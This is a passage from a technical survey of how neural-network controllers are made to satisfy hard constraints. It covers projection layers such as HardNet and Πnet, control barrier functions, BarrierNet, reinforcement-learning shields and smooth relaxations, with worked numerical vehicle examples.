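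A layer could also satisfy its constraints by always returning the same harmless output, which would make the network useless. Min and colleagues prove that HardNet does not lose expressive power in this way. If the inputs come from a closed and bounded region and $A$ varies continuously, HardNet can approximate any target function that itself obeys the constraints as closely as desired. The proof compares errors before and after the correction. The target $f^*$ is within the limits, so the raw output can exceed them by no more than the size of $A(u - f^*)$. The correction is then at most $\|A^{+}\|\,\|A\|$ times the raw error, which gives

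$$\|f^* - y\| \le \big(1 + \|A^{+}\|\,\|A\|\big)\,\|f^* - u\|.$$

Ordinary networks can make the right-hand side arbitrarily small. The factor is 1 for a true nearest-point projection onto a convex set, because such a projection never moves an output further from any allowed point. The theorem shows that good weights exist, but not that training will find them.

In one experiment, networks were trained to fit a curve on the interval from −2 to 2, with different limits on different stretches, but all 50 training points lay between −1.2 and 1.2. An ordinary network and one trained with a penalty for violations each broke the limits at about 206 of 401 test points, and the penalized network's worst violation was larger, at 3.36 against 2.39. HardNet had no violations, and its root-mean-square error was 0.40, against 1.06 for the ordinary network. This gain in accuracy came from the stretches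 without data. When the training points covered the whole interval, the ordinary network was more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.04 against HardNet's 0.06, but it still exceeded its limits by as much as 0.73.

If there are more constraints than outputs, or the constraints are convex but not linear, HardNet uses a solver. The team tested the solver on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that scores five possible manoeuvres, with 17 inequality constraints on the scores. It removed the measured violations but raised the running time from 1.3 to about 9,400 microseconds. When the team switched the layer off after training, violations returned, with an average maximum of 0.38. As with the shields in the previous section, the trained network does not have the guarantee without the layer.

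### Keeping gradients alive at the limit

Min and colleagues show that HardNet blocks learning completely when the loss would change only along directions that the violated constraints control, because the gradient then vanishes. They reproduced this with a small network with two outputs, one of them limited to 0.9. The network got stuck when trained on a single example with a learning rate of 0.01. Adding a second example with a nonzero gradient freed it, as did raising the learning rate to 0.1. They expect total blockage to be rare when a network trains on batches of varied data. As a precaution, engineers can train with a penalty instead of the layer for the first few rounds, so that most raw outputs are already allowed when the layer is added.

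Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, change the layer itself. They pick an anchor $u_0$ strictly inside the convex set and draw a ray from it through the raw output. Let $q(u)$ be the raw output if it is allowed, and otherwise the point where the ray leaves the set. The layer returns

$$p(u) = u_0 + r\big(\|u - u_0\|^2\big)\,\big(q(u) - u_0\big),$$

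where $r$ rises towards 1 and never reaches it. Every output therefore lies strictly inside the set. They prove that different raw outputs always give different final outputs, and that the layer's Jacobian is invertible wherever it exists, which is almost everywhere. No direction is ever completely flat.

If the throttle's allowed set is 0 to 0.3, the anchor is 0.1 and $r(\rho) = (1+\rho)/(2+\rho)$, a raw output of 0.9 becomes 0.224, and the slope there is about 0.046. If the right answer is 0.2, the gradient is small but points the right way.

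The layer also moves outputs that were already allowed, so a raw output of 0.2 becomes 0.15, and the network has to learn to compensate. The layer can never return exactly 0.3, so if that is the best setting, training pushes the raw output upward without end. At a distance of 10 from the anchor, the throttle is 0.298 and the slope has shrunk to about 0.0004. Schneider and Kuhn bound the resulting loss in performance by a multiple of $1 - r(M^2)$, where $M$ is the largest distance the raw output can reach. This matters in practice because the best output is often on the boundary, as it always is when minimising a linear function such as fuel use over a bounded set.

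Another way is to have the network work in coordinates that can describe only allowed outputs. Bekele and D'Oria (2026) do this in *SLP-ProbHard* for models that predict a range of possible outcomes. For equalities $Ay = b$, they start from one solution $y_0$ and let the network choose how far to move along directions that leave $Ay$ unchanged. Every prediction then satisfies the equalities, and none of these directions is flat, because moving along any of them changes the prediction.

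The trade-off returns when the constraint is an inequality. To keep a quantity such as river flow from going negative, a layer can set $y = \max(0, z)$, where the model draws $z$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The slope is 1 when $z$ is positive, which happens with probability $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Otherwise, both the prediction and the slope are zero. If the mean is one standard deviation above zero, 84 per cent of samples pass back a gradient and the rest predict zero flow. Producing more exact zeros therefore leaves fewer samples with a gradient. Bekele and D'Oria still consider projection useful for sets that have no convenient coordinates.

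### Solvers that stop early

Many convex sets have no closed formula for the nearest point. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) handles them with a fast iterative layer. The layer makes a copy of each quantity that has a limit and describes $C(x)$ using two simpler sets. In the first, all equalities hold and every copy agrees with the output it came from, and in the second, every copy lies within its limits. Projecting onto either set alone is quick for the common kinds of constraint. The layer alternates between the two projections, with a pull towards the raw output, and approaches the point of $C(x)$ nearest to that output.

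In practice the layer has to stop after a fixed number of rounds. It returns its latest point from the first set, so the equalities hold exactly (in exact arithmetic) after any number of rounds. The inequalities hold only in the limit. With simple settings ($\sigma = ½$ and $\omega = 1$ in the paper's notation) and a start at the raw output, the throttle goes through

$$0.9,\quad 0.6,\quad 0.45,\quad 0.375,\quad 0.3375,\;\ldots$$

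The excess over the 0.3 limit halves each time but never reaches zero, and the eleventh value is 0.3006. The backward pass is also approximate, because it applies the implicit function theorem to a point that has not fully converged. This error in the gradient does not affect whether the output meets the constraints.

For linear constraints, Grontas and colleagues cite a result that the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round, as it does here. For convex sets in general, ten times the accuracy can take ten times as many rounds. An engineer can't tell from either rate how many rounds a particular input needs. The team chose the number by running the layer on random raw outputs for 150 validation cases. For their largest benchmark, with 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities, they chose 50 rounds this way. The violations in 1,024 test cases stayed well below their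 threshold of 0.001. This result is good evidence about similar cases, but it does not bound the violation on the next input. Engineers can run more rounds after deployment than in training. On a smaller benchmark, this reduced the violations without changing the solution quality.

The Πnet paper also used the layer to plan the movements of several vehicles at once, with limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk. The layer did not stop the vehicles from colliding with each other, because it needs convex constraints that apply to each vehicle separately.

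DC3, a 2021 method by Priya Donti, David Rolnick and Zico Kolter, offers less certainty. It computes some outputs from the equalities, then takes a limited number of gradient steps to reduce any violation of the inequalities. If it uses a step size of 0.1 on the throttle's squared excess, each step removes a fifth of the remaining excess. After 10 steps, DC3's default, the throttle is still at 0.364. A larger step size removes the excess faster, but one above 0.5 lowers the throttle further than the limit requires. In a test by Min and colleagues with 50 inequalities, DC3 left an average of 1.9 of them violated. On the benchmark with 1,000 variables, Grontas and colleagues found that training diverged with DC3's default settings. They got it to train by cutting the step size to $10^{-8}$, but the violations were still too large for any practical use.

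| Layer | Constraints it accepts | What holds for any weights, in exact arithmetic | Measured violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet, formula | Linear and independent | All constraints | 0.00 in all tests |
| HardNet, solver | Convex | All constraints, in the limit | 0.00 on the aircraft task |
| Πnet | Convex | Equalities at once, inequalities in the limit | Below 0.001 on the benchmarks |
| Soft-Radial Projection | Convex, with a known interior point | All inequalities, strictly | None possible in exact arithmetic |
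| DC3 | Equalities and inequalities, including nonlinear ones | Nothing in general; linear constraints in the limit | Average maximum of 0.27 with 50 inequalities |

### Rounding errors and empty sets

The phrase "in exact arithmetic" matters even for a closed formula. HardNet's formula for the throttle computes $u - (u - 0.3)$ whenever the raw output $u$ is above the limit. In double precision, the 64-bit arithmetic of most scientific software, $u = 1.0$ gives 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 and then 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.30000000000000004. With $u = 0.9$, the result rounds the other way, to 0.29999999999999993. The difference would be too small to affect a car, but the first result violates the theorem's bound of $y \le 0.3$. This is a small case of the gap that Szász and colleagues found between verified networks and the same networks as deployed.

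The error can be much bigger. Networks often run in 32-bit arithmetic or less, where each operation can be off by about one part in ten million. If two constraints are almost parallel, $A^{+}$ contains very large numbers, which multiply the error. Grontas and colleagues rescale the constraint matrix to limit this effect. The rescaling also cut the rounds needed on their largest benchmark from 350 to 50. Min and colleagues report violations to only two decimal places, so 0.00 could mean anything below 0.005.

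An empty feasible set is a more serious failure. Every guarantee in the table assumes that at least one allowed output exists, and the optimisation benchmarks contain only cases where one does. On the road, the gap to an obstacle might require braking of at least 9 m/s² when the brakes can deliver at most 8. HardNet's formula for a lower and an upper limit is then

$$y = u + \max(0,\, 9 - u) - \max(0,\, u - 8).$$

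For a raw output of 8.5 it returns 8.5, which breaks both limits, and it raises no alarm.

Engineers can allow for truncation and rounding by tightening the limit. Suppose a sigmoid keeps the raw throttle between 0 and 1. After 20 rounds, the iterative layer above exceeds its limit by at most 0.0000014. If the engineers set that limit to 0.299998, the delivered throttle stays below 0.3, with ample room for rounding in double precision. The sigmoid is needed because the excess grows in proportion to the raw output, so no fixed margin would be enough if the raw output were unbounded. In larger problems, engineers would also need a proved bound on the error after a given number of rounds, which a general convergence rate does not supply.

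To cap a single output at 0.3, the program can finish with $\min(y, 0.3)$. This operation copies one of two stored numbers, so it adds no rounding error. It does not work for constraints that tie outputs together, because lowering one output can break an equality that involves another.

A final check with a fallback covers more cases. A short program tests the finished output against the constraints, rounding every calculation in the pessimistic direction. If the test fails, the program sends a command already proved safe, such as full braking. The check catches early stopping, rounding errors and empty sets, so the solver itself no longer needs a proof. The guarantee then depends on the checking program and the fallback. It still fails if no safe command is left. If a car needs to brake at 9 m/s² but can only reach 8 m/s², full braking only reduces the damage, so the system must act while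 a safe command still exists.

### Adding the layer only after training

Since the constraints hold for any weights, engineers could train an ordinary network, attach the layer afterwards and get the same guarantee, but the outputs would usually be worse.

Grontas and colleagues compared training with the layer present throughout against training with a penalty and adding the layer afterwards. They used a benchmark with 100 variables and gave each method about eight seconds of training. The objective value averaged 0.2 per cent above the optimum with the layer present throughout and 2.2 per cent above with the layer added afterwards. Constraint violations were the same, as expected, because both final systems included the layer. Longer training reduced the first gap to 0.07 per cent but did not reduce the second.

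They explain the difference with an example. Suppose the loss is lowest at 2, but outputs may not exceed 0, and the allowed output with the lowest loss is −2. A network trained without the layer learns to output 2, which the layer then changes to 0. A network trained with the layer can learn to output −2. A problem may also have no best answer without its constraints, in which case the raw outputs grow without bound.

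In a similar comparison by Min and colleagues, a conventional solver reached an average objective value of −14.28, where lower is better. A network trained with HardNet reached −13.78 and ran in 7 milliseconds, against the solver's 1,019. An unconstrained network reached −27.36 by violating the constraints, and projecting its outputs afterwards raised the value to 768. Training with a penalty and then projecting gave −12.18, so most of the deterioration came from training without the constraints. On the aircraft task, adding the layer after training instead of including it from the start made little difference. The test loss was 8.15 with the layer added later and 7.69 with it in training, a gap well within the variation between runs.

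The gap was wide again for controllers trained to steer a simulated vehicle around two obstacles. A network trained with HardNet had an average cost of 462. The average was 1,488 when the layer was added to a network trained without constraints, and 3,297, with enormous variation between runs, when it was added to one trained with a penalty. None of the three violated the safety constraint. The layer restricted only the next command at each moment, so showing that the vehicle would stay clear of the obstacles for the whole trip required a separate argument from the theory of safety filters.

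## Safety filters for systems that move

A safety filter checks each proposed command against the system's current state and changes the command if it could lead to an unsafe state. A fixed limit on each command is not enough to keep a moving system safe, because the effects of commands add up over time. For example, if a layer caps a car's closing speed at 10 m/s, every command can stay within the cap and the car can still reach an obstacle 30 m away in 3 seconds. The allowed commands therefore have to depend on where the car is, and the proof has to cover the whole trip.

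### Staying inside a safe set

Suppose a car must keep at least 5 m from a stationary obstacle. Let $d$ be the distance between them in metres and let $h = d - 5$, so the safe states have $h \ge 0$. This set of states is forward invariant if a car that starts in it never leaves it.

To keep the first case simple, let the controller command the closing speed $u$ directly. The gap then shrinks at rate $u$, so $\dot h = -u$. The filter enforces

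$$u \le \alpha(h), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The car may approach quickly while the gap is large, must slow down as it shrinks, and may not approach at all at 5 m.

For $\alpha(h) = kh$ with $k > 0$, the proof takes one line. Since $\dot h + kh \ge 0$, the product $e^{kt}h(t)$ never decreases, and therefore

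$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-kt} \ge 0.$$

With $k = 1$ per second, a car 25 m from the obstacle may approach it at up to 20 m/s. After 3 seconds, the car is at least 6 m away. In general, $h$ is a control barrier function if every safe state has at least one available command that satisfies $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$.

The filter outputs $\min(z, kh)$, where $z$ is the network's proposed speed. The proof holds for any $z$, so training the network cannot invalidate it. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) simulates almost the same case. An object heads for a target behind a wall and must stay at or beyond the 3 m mark. Its ordinary controller commands a speed of half its position, and the filter uses $k = 3$. The filter takes over at 3.6 m, where the commanded speed equals the filter's limit, and the object then approaches the 3 m mark ever more slowly.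 When the object starts at 2 m, already outside the safe set, the filter drives it back.

### Training the filter itself

If a fixed $k$ is too low, the car crawls towards every obstacle from far away. Engineers therefore let training adjust $\alpha$, and the proof then depends on how training can change $\alpha$.

Suppose training adds an offset of 2 m/s, so that the filter enforces $u \le kh + 2$. At a gap of exactly 5 m, the filter still lets the car approach at 2 m/s, so the car crosses the boundary. With $k = 1$ it settles at $h = -2$, a gap of 3 m. With $k = 0.4$ or less, the filter does not prevent it from reaching the obstacle.

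Engineers can rule out an offset by multiplying. If a network's output $m(x)$ scales the original function, the limit is $m(x)\,kh$, which is zero at the boundary whatever the network has learned. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, use this form and prove that the safe set stays invariant under three conditions:

- the learned function is zero at $h = 0$;
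- its slope in $h$ stays bounded near every point;
- at least one command meets all the constraints in every state.

The slope condition excludes functions such as $\alpha(h) = \sqrt{|h|}$, which is zero at the boundary but still allows the car to cross it. For example, $h(t) = -t^2/4$ satisfies $\dot h = -\alpha(h)$, so a car that starts at exactly 5 m can be at 4 m two seconds later. If the slope is at most $M$, an overshoot $e$ can grow at a rate of at most $Me$, so an overshoot that starts at zero stays at zero.

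Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a point that had to reach a goal past three obstacles. With a conventional filter and $k = 0.1$, the point failed to reach the goal and the average cost was 1,095. With $k = 10$, the cost was 379. Training the controller and the filter together lowered it to 226 with no violations in five runs, although the cost varied a lot between runs. HardNet's formula needs independent constraints, but this test had more constraints than outputs, and the formula violated them in about 3 per cent of cases.

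The theorem assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a computer sets a command and holds it until the next step. If the step lasts 0.1 s, the car covers at most $0.1\,kh$ before the filter can act again:

$$h_{\text{next}} \ge h - 0.1\,kh = (1 - 0.1\,k)\,h.$$

The margin stays non-negative only if $k \le 10$. At $k = 12$ and $h = 1$ m, the filter permits 12 m/s, so the car can move 1.2 m in one 0.1 s step, which leaves a margin of −0.2 m. The continuous-time proof still holds at $k = 12$, and training with a loss that rewards short journeys pushes $k$ upward. Setting $k = 10\,\sigma(r)$ and training $r$ instead keeps $k$ between 0 and 10. The filter of Zhao and colleagues has no such cap on its learned multiplier, so engineers would have to add one for a controller with a fixed time step.

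For more complicated motion, *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) tightens the barrier condition by a bound on how much can change between steps. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead allows a small overshoot and proves that a slightly larger set is invariant if the error from holding commands is small enough. In the car, if the closing speed never exceeds 20 m/s, a filter with $k = 12$ overshoots by at most a third of a metre, so setting it to 5.34 m would keep the gap above 5 m.

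### BarrierNet

*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) puts a trainable barrier filter inside a network as a layer. The layer solves the kind of quadratic programme that OptNet differentiates. Earlier layers supply a desired command and one or more positive numbers $p$, called penalties. The filter layer returns the best command that meets the barrier condition with $p\,\alpha(h)$ in place of $\alpha(h)$. Gradients pass through the solver to the desired command and the penalties. The safety requirement, the equations of motion and the limits on the commands stay fixed.

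In one of their tests, cars merge into traffic and must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. With gap $d$ and speed $v$, the barrier function is $h = d - 1.8v$. Differentiating it gives a limit on the acceleration $a$:

$$1.8\,a \le v_{\text{front}} - v + p\,h.$$

If both cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m, then $h = 4$. A penalty of 0.5 permits an acceleration of up to 1.1 m/s², and a penalty of 0.1 permits up to 0.22 m/s². The network can therefore change how early the filter intervenes by changing the penalty.

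A requirement on position alone takes one more step, because acceleration changes the gap only through the speed. For $h = d - 5$ and closing speed $v$, the filter first requires $v \le p_1 h$ and then applies a second barrier condition, with penalty $p_2$, to the difference $p_1 h - v$. The braking $a$ must satisfy

$$a \ge (p_1 + p_2)\,v - (\dot p_1 + p_1 p_2)\,h.$$

This guarantee covers fewer starting states because, as Moon and colleagues stress for filters of this type, the invariant set contains only the states that meet both requirements. With $p_1 = 1$, a car 10 m from the obstacle and approaching it at 20 m/s has $h = 5$ but is outside the invariant set.

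Xiao and colleagues prove safety if the penalties are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in their input. They suggest smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which also keeps the penalties positive. They also assume that the equations of motion are known, that the command enters them linearly, that the system starts inside the invariant set, and that the quadratic programme has a solution at every moment.

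The term $\dot p_1$ also matters, because the network changes $p_1$ while the car moves. In their robot experiments, Xiao and colleagues set it to zero, on the ground that the programme solves the problem one time step at a time. This can break the guarantee if $p_1$ falls quickly. Suppose $h = 10$ m, $v = 10$ m/s, $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0.2$, so the car is just within its limit. The network now lowers $p_1$ to 0.2, which cuts the permitted closing speed to 2 m/s. The full condition would make the car lose the other 8 m/s while $p_1$ falls. Without the term, the filter asks for only

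$$0.4 \times 10 - 0.04 \times 10 = 3.6 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

and for less as the car slows, although stopping within 10 m takes 5 m/s². A car that brakes exactly as hard as this filter demands passes the 5 m limit after 1.25 seconds and hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s. Restoring the term is not enough if $p_1$ falls within half a second, since losing 8 m/s in that time takes at least 16 m/s² of braking. Engineers therefore also have to limit how fast the network can lower $p_1$.

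In tests, BarrierNet fell slightly below the minimum following time of 1.8 seconds when it learned to imitate an optimal merging controller, which drives exactly at that limit. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to motion between time steps, which their proof leaves out. The dips did not occur when the network imitated a more cautious controller. Ordinary networks broke the limit in both cases, some by much more. In a separate test, a robot trained with an obstacle of 6 m radius also avoided larger ones, and it followed the demonstrated route more closely than a robot with a fixed filter.

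### A permitted command must always exist

A filter cannot enforce a condition that no command satisfies. This never happens in the car example when the command is a speed, because the car can always command zero, but real brakes have a limit. When the car is closing at exactly $v = p_1 h$ and $p_1$ is constant, the two-step filter requires braking of $p_1 v$. At 20 m/s with $p_1 = 1$, this is 20 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 8 m/s². Lowering $p_1$ to 0.4 reduces the required braking to 8 m/s², but the car must then be at least 55 m away to drive at 20 m/s. It actually needs only 30 m, which is 25 m to stop plus the 5 m gap it must keep.

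A better barrier function contains the braking distance:

$$h = d - 5 - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad \dot h = -v + \frac{v\,a}{b}.$$

Full braking, $a = b$, gives $\dot h = 0$, which satisfies $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$ whenever $\alpha(h)$ is not negative. The braking rule is therefore a barrier function with a permitted command in every safe state. Training can change $\alpha$ without removing that command, as long as $\alpha$ stays non-negative inside the safe set. BarrierNet's positive penalties ensure this. The multiplier of Zhao and colleagues comes from an unconstrained network and could turn negative. The filter would then require $h$ to grow, which braking alone cannot achieve, so their theorem has to assume that a permitted command exists.

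Steering adds a further difficulty. Gacsi, Cohen and Molnar (2025), in *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions*, explain that in some states the two-step condition may not depend on the command, so no command can repair a violation. In their simulation of an inverted pendulum, such a filter had no solution from some starting positions. They construct a barrier function that avoids this problem, prove that it is valid, and use it to steer a simulated car around an obstacle. Their proof allows commands of any size, so it does not cover a car with limited brakes and steering.

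Learning the barrier function from data makes this worse. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) report in *Reachability Barrier Networks* that learned barrier functions often fail the validity condition, especially when commands are limited. They tested three simulated cars that had to avoid each other. An established learning method wrongly classed the starting state as safe in 28 to 31 per cent of runs. Their method, which trains a network to solve the equation for the worst-case outcome, did so in 0.8 to 2.2 per cent. They then simulated three million starts to estimate the network's error and shrank the safe set accordingly, which gave a probabilistic guarantee. After this correction, the filter classed no unsafe starts as safe in the test, but it rejected 7 to 16 per cent of safe starts.

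Predictive safety filters remove the need to find a barrier function. Before passing on a command, the filter looks for a plan that starts with that command, respects every constraint and ends in a state where the system can safely remain, such as a standstill. If it finds one, it executes the command and stores the rest of the plan; otherwise, it follows the plan stored at the previous step. A safe plan is then always available, as long as one existed at the start and the model of the system's motion is correct.

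Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s toward an obstacle and must stay at least 5 m away from it. The car can brake at 8 m/s², makes a decision every 0.1 s and, for simplicity, has no braking delay. At a gap of 33 m, the network proposes keeping the same speed. This would reduce the gap to 31 m, from which the car could still stop 6 m from the obstacle, so the filter accepts the proposal and stores the plan to brake. At 31 m, the network again proposes keeping the same speed. The car would now stop only 4 m from the obstacle, so the filter rejects the proposal and brakes, and the car stops 6 m away. Training may change the network and even how the filter searches for plans, since a poor search only makes the filter fall back on the stored plan more often, but the check on each plan must stay the same. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) uses a similar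 idea to define an invariant set through a backup controller, and updates that controller at the same time steps as the real one.

### When the model of the motion is wrong

All these filters rely on a prediction of what a command will do. Suppose the filter treats the obstacle as stationary, but it is a cart rolling towards the car at 1 m/s. The gap then shrinks at $u + 1$, and the filter $u \le kh$ guarantees only $\dot h \ge -kh - 1$. With $k = 1$ the gap settles at 4 m, as it would if training had added an offset of 1 m/s. Engineers who know that the error is at most 1 m/s can enforce $u \le kh - 1$ instead. At the boundary the car must then back away at 1 m/s or faster, and if it cannot reverse, it has no permitted command. A larger allowance for model error therefore makes it harder to ensure that a permitted command exists.

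Some filters use a model learned from data. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on one such filter in six simulated tasks. In the drone tasks, where the model was accurate, the lowest barrier value per episode settled between about 0.24 and 0.36, so the drones stayed in the safe set. In the walking and running robot tasks, it remained near −7.8 and −18.8 throughout training. The paper links this failure to the learned model's large error, which left the filter with constraints that nearly any command satisfied.

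*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes filters that run on a model learned directly from camera images and other raw observations. A proof about such a filter applies to motion inside the learned model. Joint training that also adjusts this model can lower the loss by making the model predict safe outcomes that do not occur. An error in the estimated state has a similar effect, even when the equations of motion are right.

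### Shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from rewards, so it will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. A shield blocks those actions. Its designers first write an abstract model, which describes the system with a finite number of states and includes only what matters for safety. A program then computes which actions are safe in each state.

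A car on a road divided into cells can be described by its distance $d$ from an obstacle, in cells, and its speed $v$, in cells per step. At each step the car can raise its speed by one, hold it or lower it by one, and then it moves $v$ cells, using the new value of $v$. The program starts with all states in which the car has not crashed. It deletes every state from which all actions lead to a crash or to a deleted state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The number of states is finite, so the process ends. Every remaining state has at least one action that leads to another remaining state, and the shield permits only such actions.

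At speed 3, holding the speed and then braking takes $3 + 2 + 1 = 6$ cells. The shield therefore lets the car hold its speed at a distance of 6 cells but permits only braking at 5. By induction, the car never leaves the remaining states, however badly the controller has learned. The guarantee covers even random exploration at the start of training, because the learning algorithm never changes the table of permitted actions. The shield does not have to be differentiable, since the controller learns from rewards.

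The abstract model must include everything the real car can do. On a slippery road, the car might slide one extra cell in any step where it moves. Holding speed 3 can then take $4 + 3 + 2 = 9$ cells, but a shield built without the slide would permit it at 6. Designers can add the slide to the model as a possible outcome and permit an action only if all its outcomes are safe. A coarse model makes the shield more cautious, because the shield must treat a model state as unsafe if any real situation it represents is unsafe.

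The controller may also come to rely on the safety filter. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a robot trained only with a barrier filter performed well while the filter was active and much worse without it.

### Barrier layers for a hundred drones

Training through a barrier filter takes a lot of computation because the program has to solve and differentiate an optimisation problem at every time step of every simulated trip. According to *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, earlier methods typically handled at most 16 state variables. The paper's method trains a controller for 100 simulated quadcopters, with 1,200 state variables and 400 commands.

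The method saves memory by approximating the gradient. An exact derivative of the solver's result requires the inverse of a large matrix. The method replaces that inverse with the identity matrix, so the training program only differentiates the solver's last iteration. With 30 quadcopters, this used 235 MB of graphics memory, compared with 2,240 MB for a standard differentiable solver. With 100 quadcopters, it used 2 GB, while both competing methods exceeded the 16 GB available. As with the projection layers, approximating the gradient does not weaken the constraint.

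The paper relies on two theorems, one about safety and one about training. The safety theorem is the standard invariance theorem, by which a system that starts in the safe set stays there if the barrier condition always holds and the command varies without jumps or unbounded slopes. The training theorem, which is new, shows that an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps comes arbitrarily close to points where the cost has no direction of descent. Its assumptions include bounded states and weights, limits on how much the gradients vary, and barrier constraints that are linearly independent in every state.

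Independent constraints would also guarantee that some command satisfies them all, but only because the filter as written doesn't limit the commands. The constraints can't be independent in one of the paper's tests, where a vehicle with two commands has to avoid three obstacles, because three constraints on two numbers are never independent. A standard solver used for comparison repeatedly found no solution, especially with quadcopters. Adding slack variables made those problems solvable, but slack also allows the constraints to be violated.

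In the test runs, the lowest barrier values stayed above zero for all six tasks. However, the controllers acted only every 0.2 s, and the invariance theorem requires the condition to hold between those moments too. The positive values are good evidence of safety in the simulated trips, but they do not prove that the sampled controller is safe. A proof for real quadcopters would need a discrete-time condition, limits on the motors and a bound on the solver's error.

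### Training a controller that needs no filter

In differentiable predictive control, the finished system has no safety filter. Engineers write the equations of motion into the training program, simulate whole trips with the network in control, and send gradients back through the simulation. The controller is fast because it is a plain network, but no other component corrects its commands.

Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, look for a guarantee that works without one. They train the network until its own commands satisfy a barrier condition at every step $t$ of every training trip:

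$$r_t = h_{t+1} - (1-\eta)\,h_t > 0, \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1.$$

For the car with commanded speed, $\eta$ corresponds to $k$ times the step length, so $\eta \le 1$ means $k \le 10$ for a 0.1 s step.

The argument then extends from the training trips to their surroundings. Suppose $r_t$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two states. If a training state has a margin of $r_t$, every state within a distance of

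$$\varepsilon = \frac{r_t}{L}$$

also satisfies the condition. With $r_t = 0.1$ and $L = 2$, the network is safe within 0.05 of that state. If such balls cover all the safe states that the system can reach at each time step, every trip stays safe. Wu and Drgoňa use the compactness of this set (it is closed and bounded) to argue that finitely many balls are enough. They assume that a safe continuation exists from every safe starting state, and that the motion, the constraints and the network all have bounded slopes.

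They also state that the probability of a violation never rises as training trips are added, and reaches zero after finitely many trips. The proof adds new balls to the existing ones. But in practice, training on more trips produces a different network with different margins and a different $L$, so the old balls may not remain. They describe their theorems as existence results and leave bounds on the number of samples to future work.

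In the experiments, violations fell to zero. A simulated robot trained on 1,000 random maps had no collisions on 1,000 new ones. For an unstable linear system, 3.6 per cent of test trips diverged after training on 50 samples, and none did after training on 100. A quadcopter with 12 state variables, simulated with linearised equations, needed only 16 samples to pass 2,000 tests.

The theorem probably doesn't explain the quadcopter result. In 12 dimensions, covering a cube ten times as wide as each ball takes at least $10^{12}$ balls, but 16 samples provide only 16 per time step. Those 16 could cover the reachable states only if each ball covered a large part of them. To turn the test result into a guarantee, engineers would have to compute $L$ and the margins for the finished network and check that the balls cover the reachable states. They would have to repeat this after any further training,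 because the guarantee depends on the weights.

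## Rules replaced by smooth approximations

Engineers can train a network through a solver or a barrier filter without changing what that component computes, because its gradient is usually informative. But a rule with a yes-or-no step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which gives the network no correction. Engineers therefore often replace the rule with a smooth approximation, called a relaxation. A proof about the original rule does not automatically cover the relaxation, so the guarantee depends on which of the two runs in the finished system.

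### Why yes-or-no steps block the gradient

At 20 m/s, the rule commands braking at 8 m/s² if the gap is 35 m or less, and no braking otherwise. Suppose the true gap is 34 m and the network estimates 37 m. The car fails to brake, but an estimate of 36.9 m would have produced the same command, so the gradient is zero.

A sigmoid removes the step:

$$a = 8\,\sigma(35 - d)$$

At an estimate of 37 m, the soft rule gives about 1 m/s² of braking, and lowering the estimate by a metre more than doubles it, so the network now gets a usable gradient. But if the soft rule also runs in the car, an obstacle that first appears at 35 m initially triggers only 4 m/s² of braking. Full braking follows within a fraction of a second, too late to make up for the weaker initial braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 3.3 m/s. A curve ten times steeper, $8\,\sigma(10(35-d))$, reduces the impact speed to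 about 1 m/s, but its slope a metre from the threshold is close to zero, so most of the gradient disappears again.

Engineers can avoid the collision by training with the smooth approximation and deploying the exact rule. The original proof then applies, under its original assumptions. The network adapted to slightly different commands during training, so the ride may be worse, but the guarantee still holds.

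*Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (Yang and Chaudhuri, 2022) smooths only the training loss and leaves the program unchanged. In the paper's example, the input $x$ lies between −5 and 5, and a network computes $y$ from it. If $y \le 1$, the program returns $x + 10$, and otherwise $x - 5$. The result must not exceed 1. The first branch always breaks this requirement and the second never does, so the network has to output more than 1 for every input. Ordinary gradients cannot train it to do so, because neither branch uses $y$ to compute its result.

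Their method bounds the network's output and treats the choice of branch as random. Suppose the program takes an unsafe branch when the output is at most 1. If the output can lie anywhere from −2 to 2, that branch gets a probability of ¾, because three quarters of the range is at or below 1. Raising the lower bound to −1 reduces the probability to ⅔, so the loss has a gradient that can guide training toward safety. If the exact expected loss is zero, the program is provably safe. In practice they estimate this loss from a sample of paths through the program, which they warn can miss a rare unsafe path.

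### Penalties and semantic loss

The simplest relaxation turns a rule into a penalty and adds it to the loss. No rule runs in the finished system, and the penalty competes with the task during training. Suppose the task favours an output of 2 but the limit is 1:

$$L = (y-2)^2 + \lambda \max(0,\, y-1)^2$$

The minimum is at $y = 1 + 1/(1+\lambda)$. The output is 1.1 with $\lambda = 9$ and 1.01 with $\lambda = 99$, so no finite weight removes the violation. A penalty proportional to the excess, rather than to its square, brings the output to exactly 1 once the weight reaches 2, but this result applies only to inputs seen in training. Chiatti and colleagues accordingly place relaxed rules midway on their scale of assurances, between networks trained without requirements and networks with the requirements built into their architecture.

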